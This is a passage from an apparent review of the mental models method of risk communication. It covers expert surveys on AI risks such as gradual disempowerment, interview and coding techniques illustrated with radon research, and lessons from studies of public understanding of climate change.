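Both of the permanent cases approach 100 per cent, and feedback only gets them there sooner. In this example, the difficulty of reversal matters more than the loop. Two experts could therefore agree that the loop exists but disagree about whether it ends in disempowerment, and an interviewer who asked only about the loop would miss this. The example also keeps its numbers fixed, although in reality they would change from one period to the next as AI improved.

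Repeating the nodes for each period makes a diagram much larger. The two chains have seven factors in total, so five periods would need 35 nodes. Researchers could use the long version for calculations and a simple drawing with loops to compare with what lay people say.

### Whether specialists share a model

The mental models approach compares public beliefs with a single expert model, which is a problem if specialists hold several. A Delphi study is one way to find out how far they agree. Experts give ratings anonymously, see the other experts' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study on 24 AI risks in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries taking part in up to three rounds.

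The experts had no single main worry. When each chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 27 per cent, followed by power centralisation, at 24 per cent. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. The severity scale may be part of the reason, since its top level started at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers acknowledge that such thresholds may be easier to imagine for security disasters than for gradual social change.

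The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, especially for risks without a historical record, including power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues point out that two experts who gave the same rating may have imagined different causal routes to that level of harm. The two chains also span several of the 24 categories, such as overreliance, loss of human agency, and inequality and unemployment. Experts rated severity only in areas they said they knew. Of these experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency and 66 in inequality and employment, and the survey did not ask either group whether one risk leads to the other.

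Some written comments describe parts of the causal chains. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another expected people to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn off. A third, citing gradual disempowerment, put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10 per cent if nothing changed. This expert considered users primarily responsible for avoiding it, while a fourth held developers primarily responsible because their design choices come before anyone else's. These two experts could agree on every causal link and still want very different messages for the public.

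AI researchers in general seem to think much less about gradual disempowerment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024, and asked for their single biggest worry. The largest category, malicious use, made up 11 per cent of the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) gives the full list, in which jobs made up 7.1 per cent, power concentration 3.9, overuse 3.3, deskilling 2.3 and disempowerment 1.0.

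Some of the other 99 per cent of researchers may still accept the thesis, since someone can accept every link in both chains and worry more about criminals, and the survey took place before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. The list suggests that researchers more often name separate parts of the chains, such as lost jobs or lost skills, than the outcome those parts are supposed to lead to. A team that recruited a dozen AI researchers at random might therefore produce an expert model with no leverage chain.

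### What the disagreements are about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, which often covers AI. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On both existential risk and jobs, the guests differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. Better evidence may therefore do more to bring experts' diagrams together than it would if they disagreed mainly about values.

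A comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio comes close to the leverage chain. Both said that AI would eliminate jobs, but they disagreed on whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would recover without government action. They also disagreed on two questions of value, including whether a change that is good on average still justifies government action. An influence diagram can show the causal questions as arrows. The questions of value belong in the value node, where experts have no special authority.

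In the same analysis, speakers left about a third of the causal premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. If specialists write the way these guests talk, an expert model built from their papers will lack many of the causal links they consider obvious. Interviewing the specialists would help, because an interviewer can ask what connects one step to the next.

Discussion may clarify such disagreements without resolving them. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier adversarial collaboration in which experts with opposing views on AI risk discussed their differences in small groups. It took months and produced little convergence. In that project too, the differences seemed to lie more in causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence and control than in morals. A team planning an expert model should probably not expect a workshop to produce agreement.

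Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs were incompatible, compared with only 37 per cent on employment. Many of the optimists and pessimists on employment may therefore have been describing different aspects of the same situation. They were podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts, but the result gives some reason to think that experts could share a diagram of the labour links.

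### Whose model should be the standard

A team could keep only the links that nearly all specialists accept. These would be safe to teach, but since specialists agree mostly about current facts, they would show little more than that people delegate to AI and some rely on it heavily. Almost all of the leverage chain would be missing, so researchers couldn't find out whether lay people had ever thought of it.

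Rival diagrams, one for each camp, would avoid this. They would also protect a lay person whose doubts match those of a serious critic, because her answers would fit one of the diagrams. But researchers would have to compare every interview with every diagram and decide how many camps there are. The spread of opinion in the Delphi study suggests more than two. Separate diagrams seem worth the trouble mainly when experts define terms differently, such as when one camp counts the right to vote as leverage and another counts only votes that change what a government does.

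One pooled diagram can show most other disagreements, with the disputed links marked. An extra arrow means only that an influence is possible, so an expert who thinks the influence is weak can accept the diagram and give that link a low probability. The diagram would have to include factors the critics care about, such as new kinds of work for people and laws that keep governments responsive.

Putting numbers on the arrows would be harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review informed by a workshop of 22 experts, favours networks of this kind for making causal structure explicit and for updating estimates as evidence arrives. But it notes that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from specialists, and it does not cover labour displacement. For a first study, it may be enough to record which experts accept each link and how confident they are.

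The pooled diagram seems the best choice for dependence and leverage, provided researchers score it cautiously. They could still count any link that lay people leave out as a gap, but they should count a belief as a misconception only if it conflicts with something observed, and few beliefs currently do. A person who says that new jobs will always appear disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues, but nobody can yet show that she is wrong. The study would therefore find far fewer errors to correct than a study of radon would, and more cases where the public has not heard an argument or has a different one. The choice of experts also affects the final message, which researchers can test on readers.

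Nearly all of the Delphi panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, which makes them suitable judges of what AI might do. A panel for this diagram should also include labour economists, to judge whether workers lose bargaining power when employers need them less, and political scientists and historians, to judge whether governments neglect citizens they don't tax. It should also include some people who manage offices where AI has already taken over part of the work and who know what it would take to return that work to people.

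## How lay people are interviewed and their answers compared

Once the expert diagram is nearly complete, researchers can plan interviews with the people who face the hazard. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, the handbook's fourth chapter, advise against designing the interview any earlier, because the diagram guides which topics to cover. But they also want the interviewer to impose as few of other people's ideas and words as possible. An interviewer who went through the diagram node by node would cover every topic, but would also teach the interviewee what the diagram contains. Interviewers therefore usually keep the diagram out of the conversation until late.

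### The order of the questions

Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, describes the Carnegie Mellon group's interviews about radon. The interviewer opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." This suggests that radon might be risky but doesn't mention cancer, basements or test kits, so the interviewee decides where to start and which ideas to connect.

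The interviewer then follows up on whatever the person has raised. If someone says that radon "gets into the house", the interviewer can use the same words to ask how it gets in. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend using neutral prompts, such as asking the person to say more, until the person has nothing to add.

After that, the interviewer asks about each area of the expert diagram. In the radon study, these included exposure (where radon comes from and how it moves and builds up in a house), health effects, and ways to test for radon and reduce it. The interviewer might also ask how radon compares with smoking, and whether the person's own risk at home is low or high. A worksheet helps the interviewer track which topics have come up.

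The sorting task comes last, after the interviewer has recorded the person's unprompted answers, so it can't affect those answers. In the radon study, people sorted photographs, which are a much stronger hint than a question. A picture of a cracked basement floor, for example, could give someone a new idea.

Open questions come before specific ones because an interviewer can't undo the effect of a specific question by asking an open one afterwards. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give an example from interviews about smart meters, which electricity companies were installing so that they could charge more at peak hours. When people were asked only what they had heard about the meters, they were favourable, but wrongly expected the meters to show how much electricity each appliance used and suggest ways to save. If the interviewers had first asked about peak pricing, they would have revealed the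 meters' purpose and never learned of the misconception.

The radon results also show how much a prompt can matter. Half of the interviewees mentioned no technique for reducing radon in the interview, even when asked directly, but only a fifth mentioned none in either the interview or the photograph task. Roughly three in ten therefore seem to have mentioned one only after looking at the pictures. They may have known it already, or the pictures may have suggested it. If the pictures had come first, these people would have looked as well informed as those who needed no help.

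Interviewers can also supply beliefs by accident. If someone is searching for a word and the interviewer asks "do you mean the foundations?", the interviewer has introduced an idea the person may not have had. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise interviewers to wait, and to stay encouraging even when an answer seems wrong. They find that specialists in the hazard have particular trouble not correcting people, so an experienced interviewer from outside the field may do better. Interviewers can leave corrections until the end. After interviewing adolescents about HIV, for instance, their team gave them the number of an AIDS hotline.

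*Sample transcripts of mental model interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), an appendix to the handbook, includes a radon interview in which the interviewee asks for information and the interviewer puts off answering. The transcripts come from the group's first study, which did not follow all of the guidelines the group later wrote, so the radon findings may reflect a little more prompting than the handbook allows.

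Most researchers interview people one at a time, in person or by telephone. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against focus groups because people tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group does not share. Ho, Ou and Ong (2023) still used groups in *Exploring the general public's and experts' risk and benefit perceptions*, a study of views on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. They spoke to 29 members of the public in Singapore in three groups and 11 experts in a fourth. They argue that group discussion can bring out opinions that would be hard to elicit one to one. It may do so, but researchers then can't tell which beliefs participants already held and which they adopted during the discussion.

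### Coding the answers

Coders compare each statement in the transcripts with the expert diagram. In the radon study, they recorded matching statements on the diagram and listed the others separately. The three statements below are invented examples.

The first is "It comes up through the cellar floor, and once it's in the walls you'll never get it out." A coder would split this in two. The first half matches the expert model's link from radon in the soil to radon in the house. The second half is a misconception, because in the expert model a repair works.

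The second is "It's pollution, basically, and it isn't good for you." This is true, but it also applies to smoke, lead and carbon monoxide. A coder would class it as a vague belief about health effects. The belief would not help the speaker decide whether to open a window or buy a test kit.

The third is "If we got a bad reading, we'd never sell the house." If the diagram has no node for the price of the house, the coder needs a new code. The concern is not an error, and it could affect the decision to test, because a family that plans to move might prefer not to know.

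Gaps are harder to spot because they leave nothing in the transcript to code. Coders find them by checking which parts of the diagram a person never mentioned. In interviews about childhood vaccination, for example, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom found that people described immunity as something the vaccinated person gets but left out herd immunity, the protection a community gains when most of its members have had the vaccine.

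Because coding involves judgement, two people code each interview independently after practising on transcripts from outside the study. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70 per cent agreement relatively good for a complex scheme, and note that researchers usually correct for chance. The correction matters most for rare codes. If two coders each labelled a random 10 per cent of statements as misconceptions, they would agree about 82 per cent of the time, mostly on statements that neither had labelled. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

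κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, coders who agreed on 90 per cent of statements would have a kappa of only 0.44. If coders keep confusing two codes, researchers can merge them, but they then lose the distinction the codes were meant to capture.

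### What the radon interviews found

Bostrom, Fischhoff and Granger Morgan published the radon study in 1992. Bostrom lists some of the beliefs it found about what radon does and where it comes from:

| Belief about radon | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Causes cancer | 63% |
| Affects plants | 58% |
| Contaminates blood | 38% |
| Causes breast cancer | 29% |
| Contaminates things in general | 25% |
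| Comes from garbage | 21% |
| Contaminates water | 21% |
| Causes lung cancer | 21% |
| Has effects that depend on smoking | 21% |

Most people knew that radon causes cancer, but more mentioned breast cancer than lung cancer, the cancer it is known to cause. The mistake matters most for smokers, because radon is much more dangerous to them. Someone who thinks of radon as a cause of cancer in general has no particular reason to connect it with cigarettes.

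Radon is a radioactive gas, and half of any amount decays in just under four days. The radon already in a house therefore soon goes once a repair keeps new gas from building up. Several of the other beliefs imply instead that radon contaminates whatever it touches. Bostrom reports that more than 30 per cent of the people studied held beliefs about contamination and did not mention decay.

People may therefore believe that a house stays contaminated permanently because they reason soundly but don't know that radon decays. They know that toxic waste can ruin land for decades, so they could reasonably expect the same of a house. This would fit Bostrom's 1997 observation that lay misconceptions often come from missing details or from misjudging which parts of a process matter most. It would also mean that a leaflet could correct the belief by explaining decay. The interviews can't confirm this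 explanation, because some people may have known that radon decays and not thought to say so.

The belief is worth correcting because it can make a test look like a waste of money, as in the radon calculation. More interviewees believed that radon affects plants, but that belief would probably have little effect on whether someone bought a test.

### Completeness and accuracy

Bostrom concludes that people's knowledge of radon was less accurate than complete. Completeness is how much of the expert model a person covers. She explains that beliefs reduce accuracy when they are too general, peripheral to the person's decisions or wrong, so a vague statement can count against accuracy even if it is true.

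One simple way to score a person's answers is to measure their completeness and accuracy. Completeness is the number of expert concepts the person mentions correctly, divided by the number of concepts in the expert model. Accuracy is that same number of correct concepts divided by the number of claims the person makes. Suppose an expert model of radon risk has 10 basic concepts, and a man makes 15 claims, of which six match the model and nine are vague, peripheral or wrong. His completeness is 6/10, or 60 per cent, and his accuracy is 6/15, or 40 per cent. A woman who says only that radon causes lung cancer has a completeness of 10 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent.

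The two scores require different messages. A list of additional facts might help the woman but might not change the man's nine other claims. The scores also depend on how long people talk. A patient interviewer will hear more correct concepts and probably more errors, so researchers should be cautious about comparing scores from studies with different interview methods.

Maharik and Fischhoff (1992), in *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space*, also used several statistical measures alongside what people said. They interviewed 30 lay activists about nuclear power on spacecraft and found a complex pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A single score would have hidden that pattern, which communicators need to decide what to write about.

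### How many interviews are enough

Interviews take a long time to conduct and code, so researchers commonly stop when new ones no longer produce new beliefs, a point known as saturation. According to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs. Many teams conduct more. The percentages in the radon table fit a sample of 24 people, and *Know What to Do If You Encounter a Flash Flood* (Lazrus, Morss and colleagues, 2016) analysed 26 interviews with members of the public in Boulder, Colorado.

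A short calculation shows why such small numbers can work. If a share p of the population holds a belief, the chance that one randomly chosen person does not hold it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n people hold it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that it turns up at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a belief that 10 per cent of people hold, 20 interviews give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

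| Share who hold the belief | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 45% |

A team that interviews ten people will almost certainly hear a belief that 30 per cent of people hold, but it would need 59 interviews to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing one that 5 per cent hold.

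The chance of catching every belief is lower than the chance of catching any particular one. If ten beliefs are each held by 10 per cent of people, a team that does 20 interviews should expect to miss about one of them. A team that stops after a few interviews with nothing new may still have missed rare beliefs. If it has yet to hear a belief that 5 per cent of people hold, it has an 86 per cent chance of missing that belief in the next three interviews as well.

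The formula also assumes that everyone who holds a belief mentions it. If only half of them do, a belief that 10 per cent hold is as hard to find as one that 5 per cent hold, and the chance of hearing it in 20 interviews falls from 88 to 64 per cent. Focus groups need even more caution, because once one person has raised an idea, the others are no longer independent chances to hear it. The 29 people in Singapore were therefore worth fewer than 29 separate interviews.

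Small interview samples can miss rare beliefs, which matters for a study of dependence and lost leverage. If 2 per cent of the public had worked out for themselves that institutions might stop needing people, there would be about a two in three chance that none of 20 interviewees had the idea. A team that never heard it could say that the idea was uncommon, but not that the public had never thought of it.

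### Why the interviews can't show how common a belief is

A sample can be large enough to find a belief but much too small to measure how common it is. Five of the 24 people in the radon interviews is 21 per cent, but if those 24 were a random sample, the share in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 per cent. The interviews therefore can't show whether more people associate radon with breast cancer than with lung cancer, since the difference between 29 and 21 per cent is only two people.

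Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend recruiting interviewees from diverse backgrounds to find as many different beliefs as possible, so the interviewees are not usually a random sample. A team might include two farmers, two nurses and two landlords, even though landlords are a small part of the population. This makes unusual beliefs easier to find, but it also makes the percentage of interviewees who hold a belief a poor estimate of the percentage in the population.

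When an interviewee doesn't mention a belief, it is also unclear whether they hold it, as the photograph task showed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a structured questionnaire to ask everyone about the same statements, and they can give it to a much larger sample. They still need to do the interviews first, because otherwise they might leave out beliefs they had never heard of or use words people don't understand.

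### Whether people invent their answers

People often answer questions about things they have never considered. A man who first hears of radon from the interviewer may put together an account from what he knows about gas leaks and rubbish tips, and become more committed to it as he talks. The researchers would then be recording a mental model he formed during the interview. Asking open questions first stops the interviewer from supplying the content, but it doesn't prevent this.

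One reply is that people do not improvise at random. In the radon study, about one in five said that radon comes from garbage, although the opening question had not suggested this. They were presumably drawing on shared ideas about gas, rot and contamination. They would probably draw on the same ideas when reading a leaflet about radon, so a communicator needs to know about those ideas whether or not the interviewees had a theory of radon before the interview.

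This reply works better for designing messages than for explaining behaviour, because a belief someone formed during the interview can't have influenced her earlier decision not to test her house. Johnson (1993), in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, noted that nobody had yet explicitly tested how mental models might affect people's risk perceptions. The interviews alone could not have settled this, because they show what people say about a hazard but not what they go on to do.

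Researchers can check how stable the answers are by reinterviewing some people a few weeks later with the same opening question. They can also code unprompted and prompted statements separately. Both checks would be useful in a study of AI. A bookkeeper who uses AI every day has probably thought about whether she could still work without it, but she may never have thought about whether her government needs her taxes, so her answer to that could be mostly improvised.

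### Whether the comparison treats the public as deficient

Johnson mainly objects that research on risk perception often treats knowledge as a single scale, with experts at the top and everyone else below. On this view, conflict over a hazard comes mainly from public ignorance, and education should lead people to agree with the experts. Many earlier studies quizzed people on isolated facts, such as which fuel a nuclear plant uses, and he warns that the mental models approach may not solve their problems. He argues that this approach also implicitly treats technical knowledge as all that matters, and that its value depends on how accurate and complete the expert diagram is.

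His example is a 1991 study of floods by Tamara Lave and Lester Lave, the economist on the Carnegie Mellon project. The experts' diagram left out urbanisation, which makes more water run off the land. City residents may have understood this well, but because of the omission the study could not test whether they did.

Lay people can also be right when officials are wrong. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British sheep farmers doubted officials' confident statements about its local effects. The farmers knew how uncertain farming was, and they had reason to distrust earlier statements about radiation from a nearby nuclear plant. Scientific data later supported their caution. A coder using the official account as the standard would have recorded their doubts as misconceptions.

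A partial reply is that researchers using the approach look only for errors that affect people's decisions. Johnson applies a similar test himself. He describes a city with widespread chromium waste, where experts worried about a rumour that some residents thought chromium was a disease. He considers the mistake insignificant unless it stops people from protecting themselves or properly weighing their risk.

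The stronger reply is that lay concepts can correct the expert model. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff reject the view that poor communication is mainly the public's fault, and they treat factors that experts missed as gaps in the expert model. In the Kenyan poultry study, if the experts' diagram had covered only bacteria and disease, a farmer who talked about losing customers would have seemed off topic. His refusal to use the disinfectant dip makes sense once the diagram includes shoppers' fear of the disinfectant.

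Ho and colleagues found a similar difference in Singapore. Members of the public worried that cultured meat might conflict with religious and racial dietary customs, while experts worried that investment was uncertain because nobody knew whether consumers would accept the product. These concerns may be part of the same causal chain, since dietary customs affect what people buy, and sales affect investment. If so, each group supplied a part of the diagram that the other left out.

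This only works if researchers act on what they hear. They can put a statement on the list of concepts outside the diagram and leave it there. The omission would not show up in the usual scores, which only measure how well lay people cover the experts' concepts. A team could fairly easily also calculate what share of the relevant concerns raised in the interviews had appeared in the experts' first draft. For a hazard like lost leverage, where the experts' diagram is based mostly on argument, a low share would be a reason to revise the diagram before classing anyone's belief as a mistake.

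## What the method found about climate change, a slow hazard

Researchers have probably used the mental models approach to study climate change for longer than any other slow hazard. Like gradual disempowerment, climate change comes from many ordinary decisions, and no single event marks its arrival. The Carnegie Mellon group interviewed people about it in the early 1990s and ran a survey in 1992. Some of the same researchers repeated the survey in 2009, so the results show which beliefs lasted through years of heavy news coverage.

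### Worried, but about the wrong causes

*What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change* (Bostrom, 1994) describes early interviews in which people regarded global warming as bad and highly likely. Many thought it had already started. They often attributed it to cars, heat and fumes from factories, spray cans, and pollution in general. Many took "greenhouse effect" literally and thought it caused a hot and steamy climate.

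They also tended to confuse warming with damage to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. CFCs, gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, destroy ozone, and the extra ultraviolet light can cause skin cancer. The interviewees often listed spray cans as a cause of warming and skin cancer as an effect. Both are correct for ozone depletion, so people were using accurate knowledge of one hazard to explain another.

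Their remedies fitted this account, in that they typically proposed controlling pollution in general and made few links to carbon dioxide or energy use. They also seemed unfamiliar with the existing ban on nonessential uses of CFCs. Because of that ban, giving up hairspray for the sake of the climate would probably not have reduced CFC use.

In *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the interviews to write a questionnaire about causes, effects and remedies. In 1992 they gave it to two groups of well-educated people in Pittsburgh who were easy to reach. Respondents had a poor grasp of two basic facts, namely that any significant warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide, and that burning fossil fuels is the largest source of the extra carbon dioxide. According to Whitmarsh (2009), only 18 per cent named burning fossil fuels as a cause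 without prompting. The general public might have done worse, but the study can't show this because its respondents weren't a representative sample.

Read and colleagues considered two mistaken beliefs the most critical. People confused climate change with ozone depletion, and they had difficulty telling actions that affect the climate from good environmental practice in general. Someone who makes the second mistake may recycle carefully, feel he has done his part, and never think about how his town makes its electricity.

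### What had changed by 2009

Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010), in *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, gave the same questionnaire to a similarly well-educated group in 2009. These respondents rarely mentioned ozone depletion and were far more likely to volunteer energy use as a major cause. They had also begun to distinguish measures that address climate change from general environmental measures. But they still did not fully understand the two basic facts about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and many now named natural processes and historical climate cycles as key causes.

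*Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson, 2011) reports less encouraging results from a separate set of 56 interviews in the Pacific Northwest in 2008. Of the interviewees, 51 per cent named fossil fuel use as a cause, nearly a third named carbon dioxide, and 20 per cent named both. About three in five of those who named fossil fuels therefore did not mention carbon dioxide, the gas that connects fossil fuel use to warming. Some of them probably knew about it but didn't say so. Interviewees hardly mentioned feedback loops or thresholds.

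The most common answer, given by 60 per cent of those interviewed, was "pollution". When the interviewers asked what kind, some people meant burning coal and oil, while others meant littering. A survey with a "pollution" checkbox would have counted both as the same belief.

Interviewees named ozone almost as often as carbon dioxide, whereas respondents to the 2009 survey rarely did. The two studies differed in place, sample and method, any of which might explain this. Weber and Stern (2011), in *Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States*, think confusion between ozone depletion and climate change became less common as the ozone hole dropped out of the news. If so, people may have stopped citing ozone because they no longer heard about it, not because anyone had explained the difference. Weber and Stern judge that confusion between climate change and pollution was at least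 as common as in the early 1990s.

### How long carbon dioxide stays in the air

Ordinary air pollution, such as smog, usually leaves the air within hours or days, but much of the carbon dioxide that people add stays for hundreds of years. *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain* (Dryden, Morgan and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys that tested whether people know this. The researchers mailed the first to 400 randomly chosen households in the county around Pittsburgh and received 119 replies. They then put the same two main questions to 1,013 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

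In one question, respondents imagined that the world's factories, transport and power plants had stopped emitting common air pollution, and estimated how long the amount in the air would take to fall to what it was before these sources existed. The other question was the same but about carbon dioxide. Respondents chose from six answers, ranging from "hours to days" to "never".

People typically answered "decades" when asked how long air pollution and carbon dioxide stay in the air, and more than 70 per cent of each sample gave the same answer for both. They greatly overestimated how long air pollution lasts and greatly underestimated how long carbon dioxide does. They seem to have grouped the two together as dirt in the air. If they had simply applied accurate knowledge of smog to carbon dioxide, they would have answered "hours to days" both times.

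The six answer choices did not include "don't know". In an earlier national survey that Dryden and colleagues cite, two-thirds of Americans said they did not know how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. Some of those who chose "decades" were therefore probably guessing, and someone guessing could easily give the same answer for carbon dioxide and air pollution. The study is better evidence that people don't distinguish the two than that they firmly believe carbon dioxide lasts for decades.

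### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that builds up, such as the water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock. The two are related by a simple sum:

level next minute = level now + inflow − outflow

Suppose a bath holds 100 litres and drains at 5 litres a minute. The table shows what happens over the next ten minutes at different tap settings.

| Tap, litres a minute | Water in the bath after 10 minutes |
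|---|---|
| 10 | 150 litres |
| 8 | 130 litres |
| 5 | 100 litres |
| 0 | 50 litres |

If the tap is turned down from 10 to 8, the water keeps rising. Halving the flow to 5 only holds the level steady, and even with the tap off, the bath is still half as full as it was at the start. Someone who treats the stock as a flow expects the water level to fall whenever the tap is turned down.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, found this error among graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most believed that the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere could stabilise while emissions stayed above the rate of removal. At the time, emissions were about twice that rate, as in the first row of the table. The students were highly educated, so more schooling alone seems unlikely to prevent the mistake. Sterman and Booth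 Sweeney argue that the mistake supports a policy of waiting, because if the amount of gas rose and fell with emissions, people could safely keep emitting until the harm was obvious.

This expectation works well for smog because smog disappears quickly. If half of it disappeared each day, less than 1 per cent would be left a week after emissions stopped. If a gas lost 1 per cent a year, 74 per cent would remain after 30 years. Both accumulate in the air, but smog clears so quickly that its level closely follows current emissions. Weber and Stern therefore consider the confusion with pollution especially troublesome, since it leads people to expect the air to clear soon after emissions fall.

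People also misjudge climate deadlines. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, published in October 2025, reports surveys in Britain, Canada, Chile and Germany on when global emissions had to peak to keep warming to 1.5°C. The correct answer, 2025, was the second or third least popular of six options in every country, and only 10 per cent of German respondents chose it. Respondents may simply have been unfamiliar with the target, rather than reasoning badly about stocks.

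### Whether the error affects what people want

In the Pittsburgh mail survey, 81 per cent of respondents agreed that the only way to avoid serious future changes in the climate was to act now. Beliefs about how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere did not predict who agreed. The analysis covered only about 100 people, most of whom wanted action, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

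Political party predicted whether people wanted action now, and so did holding any of what Dryden and colleagues call "indiscriminate green beliefs": that nuclear power is a significant cause of climate change, that spray cans are, or that renewable energy could reliably meet American demand for electricity. The model's estimated chance of wanting action now was 98 per cent for Republicans with at least one of these beliefs and 17 per cent for those with none, although only 11 people were in the second group.

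Of the people who correctly thought that humans were the main cause of climate change, 54 per cent also blamed spray cans, compared with 22 per cent of others. Much of the support for action may therefore have come from a general wish to protect the environment. A leaflet that corrected the belief about spray cans might leave that support unchanged or weaken it, and the survey can't show which.

How long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere could still matter to voters' decisions. Dryden and colleagues argue that voters would make better-informed choices if they understood that climate policy has to last for many decades. Someone who expects the air to clear in 20 years might vote for a carbon tax today and reasonably want to repeal it later.

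Causal beliefs may also affect which remedy people choose more than whether they want one. *Laypeople's Affective Images of Energy Transition Pathways* describes research in which people who blamed carbon dioxide supported measures aimed at carbon, such as taxes on fossil fuels. People who blamed natural events such as volcanoes were the strongest supporters of engineering technologies.

### What might carry over to AI

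People in the early climate interviews were worried about warming but rarely connected it to energy. The likeness between climate change and slow AI-driven change is a hypothesis to test, but it suggests that people could also be very worried about AI without any idea how dependence or lost leverage would come about.

People might also borrow an account from a more familiar hazard. Someone who thinks of AI as another recession will expect the jobs to come back, and someone who thinks of it as a faulty appliance will expect to switch it off. People can hold on to a borrowed account despite a lot of contrary experience. Weber and Stern describe early English settlers who expected Newfoundland to have a moderate climate because it lies south of London. After repeated cold and failed crops, they kept the theory and made more complicated excuses for it. Memory may not do much to correct such beliefs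 either. When researchers asked Illinois farmers about recent growing seasons, those who believed the climate was changing remembered a trend and those who believed it was constant remembered none, though both groups made errors of similar size.

People could also make the error about stocks when they think about skills. Suppose an office has 20 people who can close the accounts by hand. Two retire each year and the office trains two more. It then buys an AI system and trains only one person a year. Ten years later, it has ten people who can do the work, although it never stopped training them. Cancelling the system would not bring back the other ten. If the office then trained four people a year, with two still retiring, it would need five years to get back to 20.

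The comparison with carbon dioxide is weaker here, because an office can decide to train people faster, while no natural process removes carbon dioxide quickly. How much lost skill can be recovered depends on how much people are willing to pay for training, so a manager who says her office could recover may be right.

In *Public Understanding of Climate Science, Extreme Weather and Climate Attribution*, Dryden Steratore (2019) used interviews and a national survey and found that people thought individuals could cut emissions more than they likely can without wider action. People might similarly think they can protect their bargaining power against AI by keeping up their own skills, even though those skills do little to help a worker bargain if her employer no longer needs the work.

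The biggest difference between climate change and lost leverage is in the expert model. By the time of the 1992 survey, scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory in Hawaii for more than 30 years. Weber and Stern cite a later count, based on signed public statements about climate change, in which 97 to 98 per cent of the most active and prominent climate scientists endorsed the main conclusions. Dryden and colleagues could therefore mark "decades" as wrong. Researchers could mark few answers about lost leverage wrong in this way, because its causal account is mostly argument and partly forecast. In *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) consider it ethically necessary to include experts with opposing views when a topic is contested and value-laden, as lost leverage is.

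Reynolds and colleagues could also reuse a questionnaire after 17 years because the main cause of warming had not changed. A survey about AI would need new correct answers each time it was repeated. For example, if half of office workers said this year that they could do their jobs without AI, and a quarter said so five years later, both groups might be right.

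## Interview studies of how the public explains AI

No published study appears to have applied the full mental models approach, from expert diagram to tested message, to any kind of AI. No one appears to have applied even part of it to slow social changes such as growing dependence or lost leverage. Researchers have mapped mental models of AI in driverless cars, and others have interviewed the public about AI using different methods. Most of these studies asked more about what people thought of AI than about how one change would lead to another, but some interviewees offered explanations anyway.

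### Partial uses of the method

The nearest thing to an application of the approach is Ho and Goh's (2025) *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, which mapped what drivers, non-drivers and technology developers in Singapore believed about AI in driverless cars. All three groups saw benefits in driverless transport services, but they differed notably on the technological and societal risks. The study used seven focus groups, so some participants may have picked up beliefs from others in the room. A car is also an easier subject than an economy, because people can picture it and decide whether to ride in it.

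Ann Bostrom, of the original Carnegie Mellon group, co-wrote two studies of weather forecasters. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, asked 16 US government forecasters to think aloud as they examined an experimental AI tool for predicting hail or storm type. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, added 13 more interviews. The interviews ran from October 2021 to July 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

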